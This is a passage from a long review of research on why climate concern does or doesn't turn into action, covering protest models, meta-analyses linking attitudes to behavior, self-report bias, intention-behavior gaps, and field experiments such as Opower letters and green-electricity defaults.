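Researchers who studied protest in the 1980s combined these considerations in the collective interest model. Stoutenborough and Vedlitz, in *Collective Action and Public Support for Pollution Reducing Energy Policies*, write it as:

Expected value of taking part = (p_g × p_i × V) - C + B

Here p_g is the probability that the group succeeds, p_i is the probability that the person's own contribution makes a difference, and V is the value of what the group is trying to get. C is what the person gives up to take part, and B is any benefit they get only by taking part.

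Olson could have accepted most of this. The model differs in using the probabilities people perceive, and Stoutenborough and Vedlitz note that people often overestimate their influence. If Ruth gives the campaign a 30% chance and puts her own influence at 20%, her £500 private benefit has an expected value of £30 (6% of £500). That exceeds the £20 cost even without counting altruism or good company. But her 6% estimate is 60,000 times her real chance. So some people may act because they overestimate what they can achieve, and learning the real odds would lead them to stop.

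Because the formula multiplies V by p_g, worry doesn't motivate someone who thinks the cause is hopeless (p_g = 0), however large V is. One probability can also limit the other. If the campaign is 99% sure to win without Ruth, she can add at most one percentage point to its chances. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) recounts a similar argument by some theorists of protest, that people with too much faith in success expect change to come with or without them. A campaign that keeps announcing it is winning could therefore lose some of its volunteers.

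Lubell, Zahran and Vedlitz applied the model to global warming in 2007, using a survey of Americans. Earlier versions had treated dissatisfaction with the government as the main motive for protest, but the three had found no sign of that in previous work on air pollution, so they used the perceived risk of global warming for V. Seeing more risk, believing in one's own influence, and holding stronger environmental values all predicted both support for government policies and personal behavior that affects the climate. People who discussed global warming with others were more politically active on it, and very slightly more so if those others were worried too. Living in a city that had joined a program to cut emissions made no detectable difference.

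This supports the individual terms reasonably well. But the respondents were older and better educated than Americans in general, and a single survey can't show whether people believed in their influence before or after they acted.

Stoutenborough and Vedlitz surveyed 1,525 Americans about energy in 2012. Respondents were more likely to back cleaner energy if they thought that institutions such as the Environmental Protection Agency and utility companies shared their values. The researchers defined "collective action" as supporting seven policies, such as stricter fuel efficiency rules, and being willing to use an electric, hybrid or natural gas vehicle. These take much less effort than giving up an evening to act. They also averaged their proxies for p_g and p_i, whereas the formula multiplies them. Their results therefore provide little evidence for the model's most distinctive claim, that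 worry leads to action only when people also think they can succeed.

### Identity, anger and moral conviction

In all these calculations Ruth decides alone, but social psychologists who study protest think people often decide as members of a group. In 2008, van Zomeren and colleagues combined three lines of research into the social identity model of collective action.

One line of research links protest to perceived injustice. In the 1940s, researchers found that American military police, who were promoted slowly, were more satisfied than airmen, who were promoted fast. The police compared themselves with one another, not with the airmen, so they didn't feel deprived. Hardship leads to protest when a comparison makes it seem unfair, and anger about the unfairness predicts protest better than merely noticing it.

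Another line of research is about collective efficacy, the belief that a group can achieve its goals by acting together. The last is about identity, meaning how strongly a person feels part of a group. Identifying with a movement, such as feminism, predicts protest better than identifying with the people the movement speaks for, such as women. In the combined model, identity leads to action directly, and also indirectly by making people angrier on the group's behalf and more confident in what it can do.

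Van Zomeren and colleagues give a wind farm in one's "backyard" as an example of a grievance that leads to protest. The model fits this case well because the neighbors soon become a group, have a developer to be angry with, and might win. A person who wants more wind farms to slow climate change has none of these advantages. Ruth has no obvious group of fellow victims, and she has to include herself among the people to blame because she drives a car.

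Moral conviction may matter more than group identity for someone worried about the climate, because she can think it wrong to ruin the climate whether or not she belongs to a group that suffers from it. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) added moral conviction to a model that already included identity, a sense of injustice, and the belief that acting together can work. Their paper, *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage in collective action*, pooled 403 samples with 123,707 people. They call the new version the dual chamber model, because identity and morality are the two chambers of "the protester's beating heart". All four motives also predicted whether better-off people would act in solidarity with a disadvantaged group.

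The online supplement to their review, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, breaks down the correlations. "Intention" covers both support for protest and plans to join one. The brackets in the last two columns show how many effects each figure is based on.

| Motive | Intention | Behavior | Studies that allow causal conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 (72) | 0.39 (6) |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 (10) | 0.44 (8) |
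| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 (49) | 0.29 (9) |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 (48) | 0.40 (7) |

Three of the four correlations drop by roughly a third when researchers measure what people did instead of what they intended to do. Efficacy shares 16% of its variance with intentions but only about 6% with behavior. The correlation for moral conviction doesn't drop, which would be important if it held up, but it is based on only ten effects and its plausible range is 0.24 to 0.46. The four motives together explain about 27% of the variance in collective action, most of it measured as intentions. Intentions can still predict action. Dutch farmers who told researchers they intended to join demonstrations and blockades were more likely to have done so two years later.

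Few of these studies are about climate change. In 2018, Fritsche and colleagues proposed an environmental version of the model, which also covers private acts such as saving energy. *Climate change action as a project of identity* (Vesely, Masson and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it. When people think of themselves as "we", they see their actions as part of the group's and feel less helpless. But belonging to a group promotes climate action only if its members expect such action of one another (a social norm) and believe the group can bring about change.

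This aspect of the model is only half an answer to Olson. Joining a group doesn't raise Ruth's one-in-a-million chance by much, but it may lead her to ask "what are we doing, and am I doing my share?" instead of "what can I achieve?" If enough people ask themselves that, the group gets its 100,000 evenings, even though each member's individual chance is still tiny.

Vesely and colleagues pooled 188 articles on identity and green behavior, with 414,282 participants. Identifying with a group that supports climate-friendly behavior had a correlation of 0.51 with green behavior, compared with only 0.15 for groups that have nothing to do with the environment. Seeing oneself as a green person had the highest correlation, at 0.56, while feeling connected to nature had a correlation of 0.52 and attachment to a place 0.32.

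There are good reasons to be cautious about comparing these figures with the protest ones. Vesely and colleagues corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which raises correlations. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.40 / √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.50. They also included easy acts such as not littering. And people who recycle tend to call themselves recyclers, so part of the 0.56 reflects people describing their own behavior twice.

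### Whether efficacy causes action

All of these theories include efficacy, and campaigners like it because it seems to be something they could teach. Someone may be sure that she can collect signatures, which is perceived behavioral control, and still doubt that they will do any good. Telling her that they will can move her to act only if people act because they expect to succeed. The causation may run the other way, with people saying they expect to succeed because they already act.

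Van Zomeren and colleagues proposed a way to check whether action strongly affects people's sense of efficacy. A survey taken at one moment picks up influence in both directions, while a study that changes people's sense of efficacy, or measures it before they act, should pick up mainly the effect of efficacy on action. If action strongly affects efficacy, the one-off surveys should therefore show higher correlations. But in the 2021 supplement, the average correlation was slightly lower in ordinary studies of efficacy (0.37) than in those that allow causal conclusions (0.40).

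The check is weaker than it sounds. The causal figure comes from only seven effects, and its plausible range, 0.24 to 0.54, is wide enough that a sizable difference could go undetected. The 2008 review also counted a study as causal if it measured efficacy first and action later. Someone who has marched for years will score high on efficacy and march again months later, but the earlier marches may explain both.

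The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and colleagues doubt that people base their sense of efficacy on evidence. They point out that people who are more distressed about the climate tend to report more efficacy, which is hard to explain if people are estimating the odds but easy if frightened people need to believe that something can be done. Social norms matter too. In Ines's group, it would be rude to say that nothing anyone does makes a difference, and people say "we can do this" partly to show whose side they are on.

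If Hornsey and colleagues are right, explaining to people that they can make a difference should have little effect. Oelrichs, Chapman and Hornsey (2021) write in *Ripple effects* that explicit instruction has generally failed to raise people's belief in their own impact on climate change. They designed their own message around the idea that one person's acts spread to others. Hornsey and colleagues think that imagery may work where argument doesn't. But this spread may add little to a person's actual impact. If each person who joins brings in half a person on average, the total of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on adds up to 2, and Ruth's chance rises from one in a million to two in a million.

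Even when people learn that climate-friendly actions work, they may not take them. In *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2022), short videos convinced people that such actions are effective but did not make them more committed to acting. It seems easier to lower people's sense of what they can achieve than to raise it. People who read that others weren't cooperating on global warming believed they could achieve less and became less willing to act.

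*A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for the other side. It tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, and the most consistently effective one stressed collective efficacy. But that message also told people that taking action would make them happier and bring them closer to others, which is B in the collective interest formula, so it may have worked on people who were no more confident of winning than before.

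## How closely climate concern tracks climate action: surveys and records of behavior

People who care more about the climate do somewhat more about it, but how much more depends on how researchers measure both concern and action. The link is moderate when people report both their attitudes and their behavior. It is weaker when surveys ask about the problem in general instead of a particular act, and it can disappear when researchers compare concern with estimates of people's carbon footprints.

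### Four meta-analyses

Hines, Hungerford and Tomera (1987), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Research on Responsible Environmental Behavior*, pooled 128 studies. They found that people did more for the environment if they knew about the issues, knew what to do, had favorable attitudes, felt responsible and thought that outcomes depended on what they did. But few of the studies measured these factors. Attitudes had an average correlation with behavior of about 0.37, based on nine studies, and intentions had an average of 0.49, based on six.

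Bamberg and Möser (2007), in *Twenty years after Hines, Hungerford, and Tomera*, repeated the meta-analysis with 57 samples from newer studies. The average correlation with behavior was 0.42 for attitudes and 0.52 for intentions, close enough to the earlier results that chance could explain the difference. Awareness of environmental problems, which is closer to concern than an attitude toward one particular act is, correlated 0.40 with intentions but only 0.19 with behavior. In their model, awareness leads to action indirectly, by making people feel guilty and obliged to act. The model fits the data acceptably, but no study had measured all nine of its variables, and a good fit doesn't establish causation.

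The two later meta-analyses separate private-sphere from public-sphere behavior. *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) drew on 171 academic studies and 25 polls, covering 56 countries. The paper looked at whether people believe in climate change, a lower bar than being concerned about it. *The relationship of environmental concern with public and private pro-environmental behaviours* (Lou and Li, 2023) used studies based on the New Environmental Paradigm, a questionnaire about how fragile nature is and how much people should limit their impact on it.

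| Meta-analysis | Survey measure | Behavior | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Attitude | All kinds | 0.37 | 14% |
| 1987 | Intention | All kinds | 0.49 | 24% |
| 2007 | Problem awareness | All kinds | 0.19 | 4% |
| 2007 | Attitude | All kinds | 0.42 | 18% |
| 2007 | Intention | All kinds | 0.52 | 27% |
| 2016 | Belief in climate change | Private | 0.17 | 3% |
| 2016 | Belief in climate change | Public | 0.19 | 4% |
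| 2023 | Environmental worldview | Private | 0.35 | 12% |
| 2023 | Environmental worldview | Public | 0.27 | 7% |

The low figures for belief are not surprising, since people who do very different amounts about climate change can all believe in it.

There is no good evidence that climate concern predicts public acts less well than private ones. Lou and Li found a lower correlation for public acts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they had only 10 samples for public behavior against 31 for private. In the 2016 analysis, the correlation with belief fell from 0.32 for private intentions to 0.17 for private behavior. For public acts it fell less, from 0.25 to 0.19. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that practical obstacles matter more in private life. Taking the bus, for example, requires a bus service, while almost anyone can sign a petition. The comparison between the public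 and private drops is loose because the figures come from different sets of studies.

Individual studies also vary a lot around these averages. Given the spread that Hornsey and colleagues report, the true correlation between belief and private behavior in a given study could easily be anywhere from about -0.1 to 0.4.

The link between concern and behavior also varies between societies. Lou and Li found that it depended on cultural factors, including how individualistic a society is and how much its people plan for the long term, but not on how firmly a country had built environmental protection into its institutions. Kim and Sherman report a stronger link in individualistic countries, and found similar cultural patterns in what people bought as well as in what they told researchers. They also cite evidence that climate anxiety predicts action better in richer countries.

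### How accurately people report what they do

Most of the research behind these averages relies on people's own accounts of their behavior. A 2014 meta-analysis by Kormos and Gifford found a correlation of about 0.45 between such accounts and more direct measures, according to the review *Personal and social factors that influence pro-environmental behavior*. Reported and measured behavior therefore shared only about 20% of their variance.

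That figure shows that self-reports are imprecise, but not that people exaggerate, since a correlation doesn't show whether reported amounts are higher than actual ones. *Pro-environmental behavior is exaggerated on self-report questionnaires* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes more direct evidence that people overstate their green behavior on standard questionnaires, especially if they identify strongly as environmentalists.

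Exaggeration of this kind can make concern and behavior look linked when they aren't. Suppose Ines and Colin each take the bus twice a week, but Ines, who worries more about climate change, thinks of herself as a bus rider and reports four trips. A survey of people like them would find that those who are more concerned take the bus more often.

This has probably raised some of the averages in the table. If the errors in people's reports were random, nothing could correlate with reported behavior more closely than actual behavior does, so the correlation for intentions could be no higher than about 0.45. Bamberg and Möser found a correlation of 0.52. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different studies and direct measures have errors of their own, but it suggests that people who intend to be green also overstate how green they have been.

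Bamberg and Möser also suggest that their figure may be too high because researchers may not have published small studies with weak results. Only two of the 15 correlations they found between intentions and behavior were below 0.20, and there was a gap where they would have expected such studies.

### From intentions to acts

*Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) cites meta-analyses in which intentions explained about 18% to 28% of the variance in behavior, equivalent to correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. The percentage of variance explained differs from the percentage of people who do what they intended. Suppose 100 of 200 homeowners intend to insulate their lofts, and none of the other 100 does. If intentions explain 18% of the variance, about 30 of the 100 who intend to insulate their lofts do so. If intentions explain 28%, about 44 do.

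To measure follow-through directly, researchers have to ask people what they intend to do and check later whether they did it. Osberghaus, Botzen and Kesternich (2025), in *The intention-behavior gap in climate change adaptation*, did this with more than 5,000 German households surveyed in 2012, 2014 and 2020. The surveys covered protection against floods, such as valves that stop sewage backing up into a basement, and against heat, such as fans, air conditioning and green roofs. Households carried out 25% of the flood measures they had intended and 13% of the heat measures, according to *Private Measures to Safeguard Against the Effects of Climate Change*, a summary by ZEW, the economic research institute behind the study. Dablander and colleagues give the heat figure as 12.8% of households, but ZEW counts measures, and one household can plan several.

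Free riding can't explain this gap, because a valve protects only the basement of the household that pays for it. Households still didn't carry out three-quarters of their flood plans. Some of the gap between climate concern and action therefore probably exists because people don't get round to things they intend to do.

Households that had already suffered flood damage were more likely to carry out their plans, much as the Cornell students who slept on cots were more ready to act. How capable people felt explained hardly any of the gap. Osberghaus and colleagues think fear of regret explains part of it, because people don't want to pay for protection they may never need. The least satisfied people in the data had protected their homes and then had no disaster.

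A smaller German study of 227 households that had recently suffered flood damage found much better follow-through. Of the households that intended to take an expensive measure, 79% did so, compared with 60% for cheap measures and 44% for mid-priced ones. People may not say they intend to do something expensive until they have planned it properly, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the low-cost hypothesis. The numbers were also tiny, with only 7 to 12 households planning any particular expensive measure.

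Dablander and colleagues also warn against judging a campaign by its effect on intentions. Even if people with stronger intentions act more, a message that strengthens intentions may not lead to more action. Sniehotta's message to students about what other people thought, for example, strengthened their intentions but did not lead them to act more.

### Green identity and carbon footprints

In *Good Intents, but Low Impacts*, Moser and Kleinhückelkotten used 2014 interviews with 1,012 people across Germany to test whether people who see themselves as green produce less carbon. They measured how green people considered themselves, how hard they said they tried to save resources, and how large their carbon footprints were.

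Green identity strongly predicted how hard people said they tried. People whose green identity was one standard deviation stronger scored 0.70 standard deviations higher on reported behavior, with income, age, education and other circumstances held constant. None of those circumstances made a significant difference. But the identity and behavior questions were nearly the same. One identity question was whether a resource-saving lifestyle was an important part of who the person was, and one behavior question was whether they organized their daily life to use few resources.

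Moser and Kleinhückelkotten estimated people's footprints from detailed answers about their homes, appliances, travel and food. The average was about 4.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. People with a stronger green identity had larger footprints, by roughly 4% for each standard deviation, compared with roughly 13% for each standard deviation of income. Homeowners had larger footprints than tenants.

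Greener people were more likely to buy organic food, owned more energy-efficient appliances and ate a little less meat. But their appliances used more energy in total, they traveled farther by car, and they went just as far on vacation. They seem to have put their effort into acts that save little carbon.

People with a stronger green identity also tended to have higher incomes, which pay for larger homes and more travel. This explains only part of the result, unless the researchers measured income poorly, because the 4% remains after they took income into account. Several earlier studies found that people with green motives had slightly smaller footprints, so it would be rash to conclude that caring about the environment increases emissions. Studies more consistently find that income and other circumstances matter more than motives.

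Housing can also change a person's carbon footprint without changing how much they care about the climate. If Colin's lodger moves out, Colin's share of the emissions from heating doubles.

These footprints are estimates too. Fewer than half of the people interviewed could produce their energy bills, so the researchers left the bills out and relied on people's answers. Still, people probably exaggerate their efforts more easily than they misstate the size of their apartment. Identity, income and all the other factors together explained only about 20% of the variance in footprints.

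### Psychological barriers

Other researchers have looked for psychological barriers that keep concern from turning into action. In their Portuguese survey, Vieira and colleagues tested whether such barriers moderate the gap, meaning that they change how strongly attitudes predict behavior. Each respondent chose something they thought necessary but weren't doing enough, such as eating less meat, and then rated possible reasons. These included conflicting goals, fear of disapproval, not knowing how to change, thinking change unnecessary, and feeling that one has already done enough.

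Barriers slightly weakened the link between attitude and behavior for reusing things, food, and saving water and energy. For food, a person one point higher on attitude scored 0.32 higher on behavior if their barriers score was average, and about 0.27 higher if it was one point above average. Barriers had no detectable effect on the link for driving or flying, although Vieira and colleagues had expected them to matter most for transport and food.

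The design may have hidden some effects. People rated the barriers to one action they chose, and the researchers used the same score to explain all the others. Someone who worries what friends will think of a vegetarian dinner may not worry what they think about taking the train. The survey also relied on self-reported behavior, and it can't show whether barriers stop people from acting or whether people who don't act look for reasons afterward.

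The reason people agreed with most was that the government has a responsibility to regulate the change, which averaged 4.76 out of 7. The second was that the government should make change easier, at 3.92, while "it's too hard to change my habits" averaged 3.11. Vieira and colleagues had added the two government statements to the standard list because Portuguese people tend to hold government responsible for the climate, but dropped them from the analysis because they didn't fit with the other answers. Many respondents seem to have thought the main obstacle was political, which a scale of personal barriers is poorly suited to detect.

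### Americans who say they would act

The most detailed comparison of willingness and action on public-sphere acts comes from surveys of 6,190 American adults between 2021 and 2023. George Mason University's *The attitude-behavior gap on climate action* (2024) reports how many said they would do four things about global warming if someone they liked and respected asked them to, and how many said they had done them in the past year.

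| Act | Definitely or probably would | Did so in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 51% | 16% |
| Donate money | 31% | 13% |
| Volunteer | 29% | 6% |
| Contact government officials | 28% | 8% |

People who said they were surer they would act were more likely to have acted already. Of those who said they would "definitely" donate, 56% had done so, compared with 23% of those who said they "probably" would. 30% of Americans said they would definitely do at least one of the four things, but half of those people had done none of the four.

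The half who were willing but inactive may have answered honestly. They said what they would do if a person they respected asked them, and perhaps nobody had. The most common reason registered voters gave for not contacting officials was that no one had ever asked them to. The surveys also compared what people said they would do with what they had already done, so someone who became worried last month could count as inactive.

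The next table compares the two halves with everyone else, showing how many people in each group agreed with each statement or said they took each action.

| | Willing and active | Willing but inactive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss global warming with family and friends | 78% | 50% | 23% |
| Hear other people talk about it | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| Family and friends make an effort to reduce it | 73% | 46% | 28% |
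| Family and friends think it important that I act | 71% | 59% | 31% |
| People like me can together influence the government | 74% | 61% | 36% |
| People like me can together influence companies | 62% | 55% | 35% |

Active people differ from inactive people most in how much they and the people around them talk about climate change. They differ less in collective efficacy. People willing to act are 25 percentage points more likely than everyone else to believe that people can influence the government, but active people are only 13 points more likely than inactive people to believe this. Research on protest also found that efficacy predicted intentions better than behavior. Efficacy may have more to do with whether people like the idea of acting than with whether they act.

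But the survey doesn't show that talking makes people act. Someone who volunteers for a climate group will meet other volunteers, talk to them about the climate, and perhaps become more hopeful. The active group may also include people who wrongly remember signing a petition.

The gap between willingness and participation is wider for organized campaigns. Axios' *Americans' climate action disconnect* (2021) reports a Yale and George Mason poll in which about 30% of Americans were willing to join a climate campaign but only about 1% were taking part in one.

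Protest may be the most extreme case, although nobody seems to have measured it well. Dablander and colleagues cite a survey of almost 16,000 young Americans in which 52% said they would take part in protests. Based on their own experience of protests rather than a count, they think attendance is at least a thousand times smaller, or at most about one young person in 2,000. The share who ever protest must be larger than the share at any one event, because some people go to a different march or in a different year. Even if the real difference were only thirtyfold, as it is for joining campaigns, the survey answer would be useless for predicting turnout.

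### Carbon taxes on the ballot in Washington State

Election results record behavior without relying on people's memory or honesty. Voters in Washington State, which reliably votes Democratic in presidential elections, have twice rejected a price on carbon. In 2016 about 41% voted for Initiative 732, which would have taxed carbon and cut other taxes in return. In 2018 about 43% voted for Initiative 1631, a fee on carbon that would have paid for clean energy and other environmental projects.

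About a month before the 2018 vote, a poll by the Washington pollster Elway had the measure ahead by about 50% to 36%. Even if every undecided voter had voted no, the measure would have tied rather than lost. So either some supporters changed their minds or stayed home, or the small sample included too many supporters.

The meta-analysis by Hornsey and colleagues gives some reason to expect such disappointments. Belief in climate change correlated 0.38 with putting the environment ahead of the economy, 0.32 with support for climate policies, and only 0.21 with support for a carbon tax or a similar scheme. The link weakened as proposals became more specific and more likely to cost respondents money. This pattern may not fully explain the Washington result, however, because a poll question about a carbon tax is already specific, and the Washington poll asked about the exact measure on the ballot.

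Voters also learned more about the fee as the campaign went on, much of it from opponents. The campaign against the 2018 measure cost over $30 million, most of it paid by oil companies. In 2016 some environmental groups refused to support the tax because they wanted to spend the revenue differently, so a person could care a great deal about the climate and still vote no. Someone worried about the climate may also vote against a carbon tax because they expect the state to waste the money. Kim and Sherman cite a study in which people in better-governed countries were more willing to accept a higher carbon tax, but only if they trusted their government.

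## Experiments on household behavior: what changed and by how much

Experiments can show whether people would do more if their intentions were stronger, which surveys can't. Psychologists have run many such experiments, and they and economists have also tested letters, defaults and other measures on households, sometimes on hundreds of thousands at once.

### What stronger intentions achieve

Webb and Sheeran's *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment and succeeded in strengthening their intentions. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and behavior changed by 0.36. If both follow a bell curve, about 75% of treated people had stronger intentions than the average untreated person, but only about 64% did more than the average untreated person.

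Intentions therefore seem to cause behavior, and Sniehotta's message to students, which strengthened intentions but not attendance, looks like an exception. But not all of the 0.36 comes from intentions. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, point out that Webb and Sheeran found another 15 experiments in which the treatment hardly affected intentions (0.07) but still changed behavior by 0.20. Those treatments must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people feel more capable. The 47 successful experiments strengthened intentions by 0.59 more than those 15 did, but changed behavior by only 0.16 more.

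How much a stronger intention changes behavior also depends on the act. In 11 experiments on physical activity, a gain of 0.45 in intention came with a change of only 0.15 in behavior. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Conner and Norman also describe a 2016 meta-analysis of 87 treatments that had improved people's attitudes. The treatments changed behavior by 0.38 on average, but they were better at getting people to do more of something than less of it, and they had smaller effects on frequent acts, such as what people eat, than on occasional ones, such as cancer screening. This is discouraging for the climate, because people would need to drive, fly and eat meat less, and many drive and eat meat every day.

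The reviews mostly cover treatments that had changed an intention or attitude, so they show what people do once persuaded but not how often campaigns persuade them.

### If-then plans

Ruth has meant to write to the council about her bus route since the spring. A plan might help her where more determination might not. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that specifies when, where and how a person will act. It takes the form "if X happens, I will do Y", so Ruth's could be "if I have finished breakfast on Sunday, I will write the letter".

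Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, pooled 94 studies of if-then plans and found an average effect size of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. In most of these studies, the comparison group had the same goal but no plan, so 0.65 is roughly the effect of adding a plan to an existing intention.

Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015), in *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, describe an experiment that suggests the plans work by making the right moment to act easier to notice. Participants set a goal of collecting a food coupon on their way from the laboratory to the cafeteria, and some also planned when, where and how they would do it. Before they left, everyone had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those with a plan were faster to recognize words that described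 the situation they had planned for. Of this group, 80% then collected the coupon, compared with 50% of the others, and the difference in speed statistically accounted for the difference in coupons collected.

Collecting a coupon is easy, though, and the main obstacle is forgetting. If-then plans might well help the German households that never got round to installing their flood valves. Such plans can't give Ruth a night bus, and they don't help someone who has no intention of acting. The 94 studies also averaged fewer than 100 participants each, and small studies tend to report bigger effects than large ones do.

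### Letters that compare neighbors

The company Opower ran some of the largest trials on household energy, testing a mailed "home energy report." Utilities hired Opower to send the report to customers every month or every few months. According to *Opower*, a summary from the randomized-trial research network J-PAL, each report compared a household's energy use with that of 100 neighbors in similar homes and gave advice on saving energy. By 2012, 6.2 million American households were receiving the reports.

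Opower chose at random which households received the reports, and nobody had to sign up. Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, used data from 600,000 households and found that the average program cut electricity use by 2.0%. Households in the top tenth for previous electricity use cut their use by 6.3%, and those in the bottom tenth by 0.3%. Allcott estimated that utilities would have to raise the price of electricity by 11% to 20% to get the same average cut in the short run.

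A 2% cut in electricity use is a tiny effect size. At three of Opower's sites, homes used about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, with a standard deviation of about 15, so a 2% cut is 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or a Cohen's d of about 0.04. But if all 6.2 million households had cut their use by 2%, they would have saved as much electricity as 124,000 homes use. Letters are so cheap that even this small effect compares well with other ways of saving energy.

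Comparisons with neighbors can also increase energy use. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) describe their earlier field experiment, in which households that used little energy began to use more after learning what their neighbors used. Opower's reports included messages of approval for low users, which may have helped prevent this. Allcott found no average increase among the lightest users, but also no evidence that the messages were the reason.

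Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed 234,000 households at three sites for four to five years. One utility's meters recorded electricity use daily, so they could see how households responded to each mailed report. Households cut their use within days of each of the first reports, then increased it again so quickly that the savings might have disappeared within months without more reports. After four reports, these swings had largely faded and households saved more steadily.

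After about two years, the reports stopped for some randomly chosen households, whose savings then shrank by only 10% to 20% a year. At 15% a year, a 2% saving would still be about 1.4% two years later. Households that kept getting reports saved 50% to 60% more in the following years than those whose reports had stopped, so people hadn't tired of them.

It isn't clear what the households did to save electricity. More of them joined their utility's efficiency programs, which help pay for things like insulation, but this explained only a small part of the savings. Allcott and Rogers think the rest came from habits, such as turning off lights, and from small purchases. They see the letter as a reminder to save energy, and think people who get enough reminders form habits. A reminder makes people think more about saving energy for a while, but it needn't make them think climate change is more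 serious, and many of the households may only have wanted a lower bill.

### Green electricity as the default

A default is what people get if they choose nothing. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a randomized trial in Germany in which some households had to opt in to green electricity and others had to opt out of it. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices* reports that nearly 42,000 households took part. About 7% took green electricity when they had to ask for it, compared with about 70% when it was the default. The researchers had expected the default only to double the number of green contracts. The usual conversion from percentages gives an effect size (d) of about 1.9, nearly 50 times that of an Opower letter.

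Green electricity cost these households only about $21 a year more, and Lotz warned that the result might not apply in countries where it costs more. But the effect has also appeared outside an experiment. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* describes a 2021 study of two Swiss suppliers by Ulf Liebe, Jennifer Gewinner and Andreas Diekmann, who had earlier proposed the low-cost hypothesis with Preisendörfer. Both suppliers moved their customers to renewable electricity unless they objected. The share of households on conventional electricity fell from 97% to 15% at one supplier and from 98.8% to 11% at the other. Small businesses switched back somewhat more often, but most stayed too. The change lasted for at least four years, and the switch to cleaner electricity didn't lead customers to use more of it.

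The Swiss study compared customers before and after the change, without a control group, and prices changed at the same time. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann's slides, *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, show that at the supplier that made the change in 2016, the premium households paid for renewable over conventional electricity fell from 0.03 francs per kilowatt-hour in 2015 to 0.01 francs in 2016. The smaller premium may explain some of the switching, but it can hardly explain a fall from 98.8% to 11%.

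Switching the default can change what people do without changing what they think, because it reverses which choice takes effort. When green electricity is the default, households that ignore their supplier's letter get it however much they care about the climate. In the German trial, households in counties with more support for the Green party were more likely to choose green electricity when they had to ask for it, but local support for the Greens didn't predict who had it when it was the default.

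This doesn't quite fit the Campbell paradigm. If the default had only made the act easier, differences in attitude should have become more visible. Suppose people in one county have attitudes 0.5 higher than people in another. If 7% of the less green county choose green electricity, the model predicts 11% in the greener one. If 70% do, it predicts 79%, a larger difference. So the default seems to have stopped attitudes from affecting the decision. However, votes in a whole county are a crude measure of one household's views, so Ebeling and Lotz could have missed a weak link.

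Climate concern may still play some part in Lotz's own explanation, which is that people easily find excuses for not choosing green electricity, but those who think of themselves as green find it awkward to reject it when it is the default. Follow-up experiments suggested that people hadn't simply overlooked the default. Even so, a household's green contract is poor evidence that anyone in it worries about the climate.

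Defaults can also enroll people who would rather not pay. *Nudging the Poor and the Rich* (2020) compared the contracts that Swiss customers had under a green default with those the same people chose in a survey without a default. The default reduced emissions, but it also led poorer households to pay more.

### Why the pooled estimates disagree

A few well-known trials can give a misleading picture of the typical effect. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) pooled 83 studies with about 3.1 million observations. It included only randomized trials in real settings that measured what people did, and it excluded financial incentives and regulations. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations.

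Van der Linden and Goldberg (2020), in *Alternative meta-analysis of behavioral interventions to promote action on climate change*, reanalyzed the same data and found an effect of about 0.20. Bergquist and colleagues (2023) combined 10 meta-analyses covering 430 studies. The interventions studied increased sustainable behavior by 2% to 7% compared with control groups, according to the review *Not evolved to save the planet, yet capable to promote pro-environmental action*.

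| Analysis | Trials included | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nisa and colleagues | All 83 studies | 0.09 |
| Nisa and colleagues | People who hadn't volunteered | 0.04 |
| Nisa and colleagues | At least 500 people per group | 0.03 |
| Van der Linden and Goldberg | All 83 studies | 0.19 to 0.22 |
| Bergquist and colleagues | 430 studies | 2% to 7% more people acting |

The first and fourth rows differ only in how much each study counts. In an average of this kind, a study's weight is:

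1 / (v + τ²)

Here v is the uncertainty in the study's own result, which is small for a large study, and τ² is how much the true effect varies from one study to another. If τ² is close to zero, the average depends almost entirely on the largest studies. As τ² grows, small studies get a larger share of the weight.

Suppose a small trial finds an effect of 0.34, with a sampling variance (v) of 0.04, and a huge one finds 0.03, with v at 0.0004. If τ², the variance in true effects between trials, is 0.01, the weighted average is 0.08. If τ² is 0.04, the average rises to 0.13 because the small trial gets more weight. Nisa and colleagues estimated τ² with a common method that tends to underestimate it when results vary a lot, as these do. Van der Linden and Goldberg tried four other methods, and each roughly doubled Nisa and colleagues' average.

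Van der Linden and Goldberg are right about the method, but their average gives more weight to small trials, which are the least reliable. Nisa and colleagues found an average effect of 0.34 in trials with up to 100 people per group, more than ten times the average in the largest trials. Researchers may have left small trials with disappointing results unpublished, and no choice of τ² can correct for those missing results.

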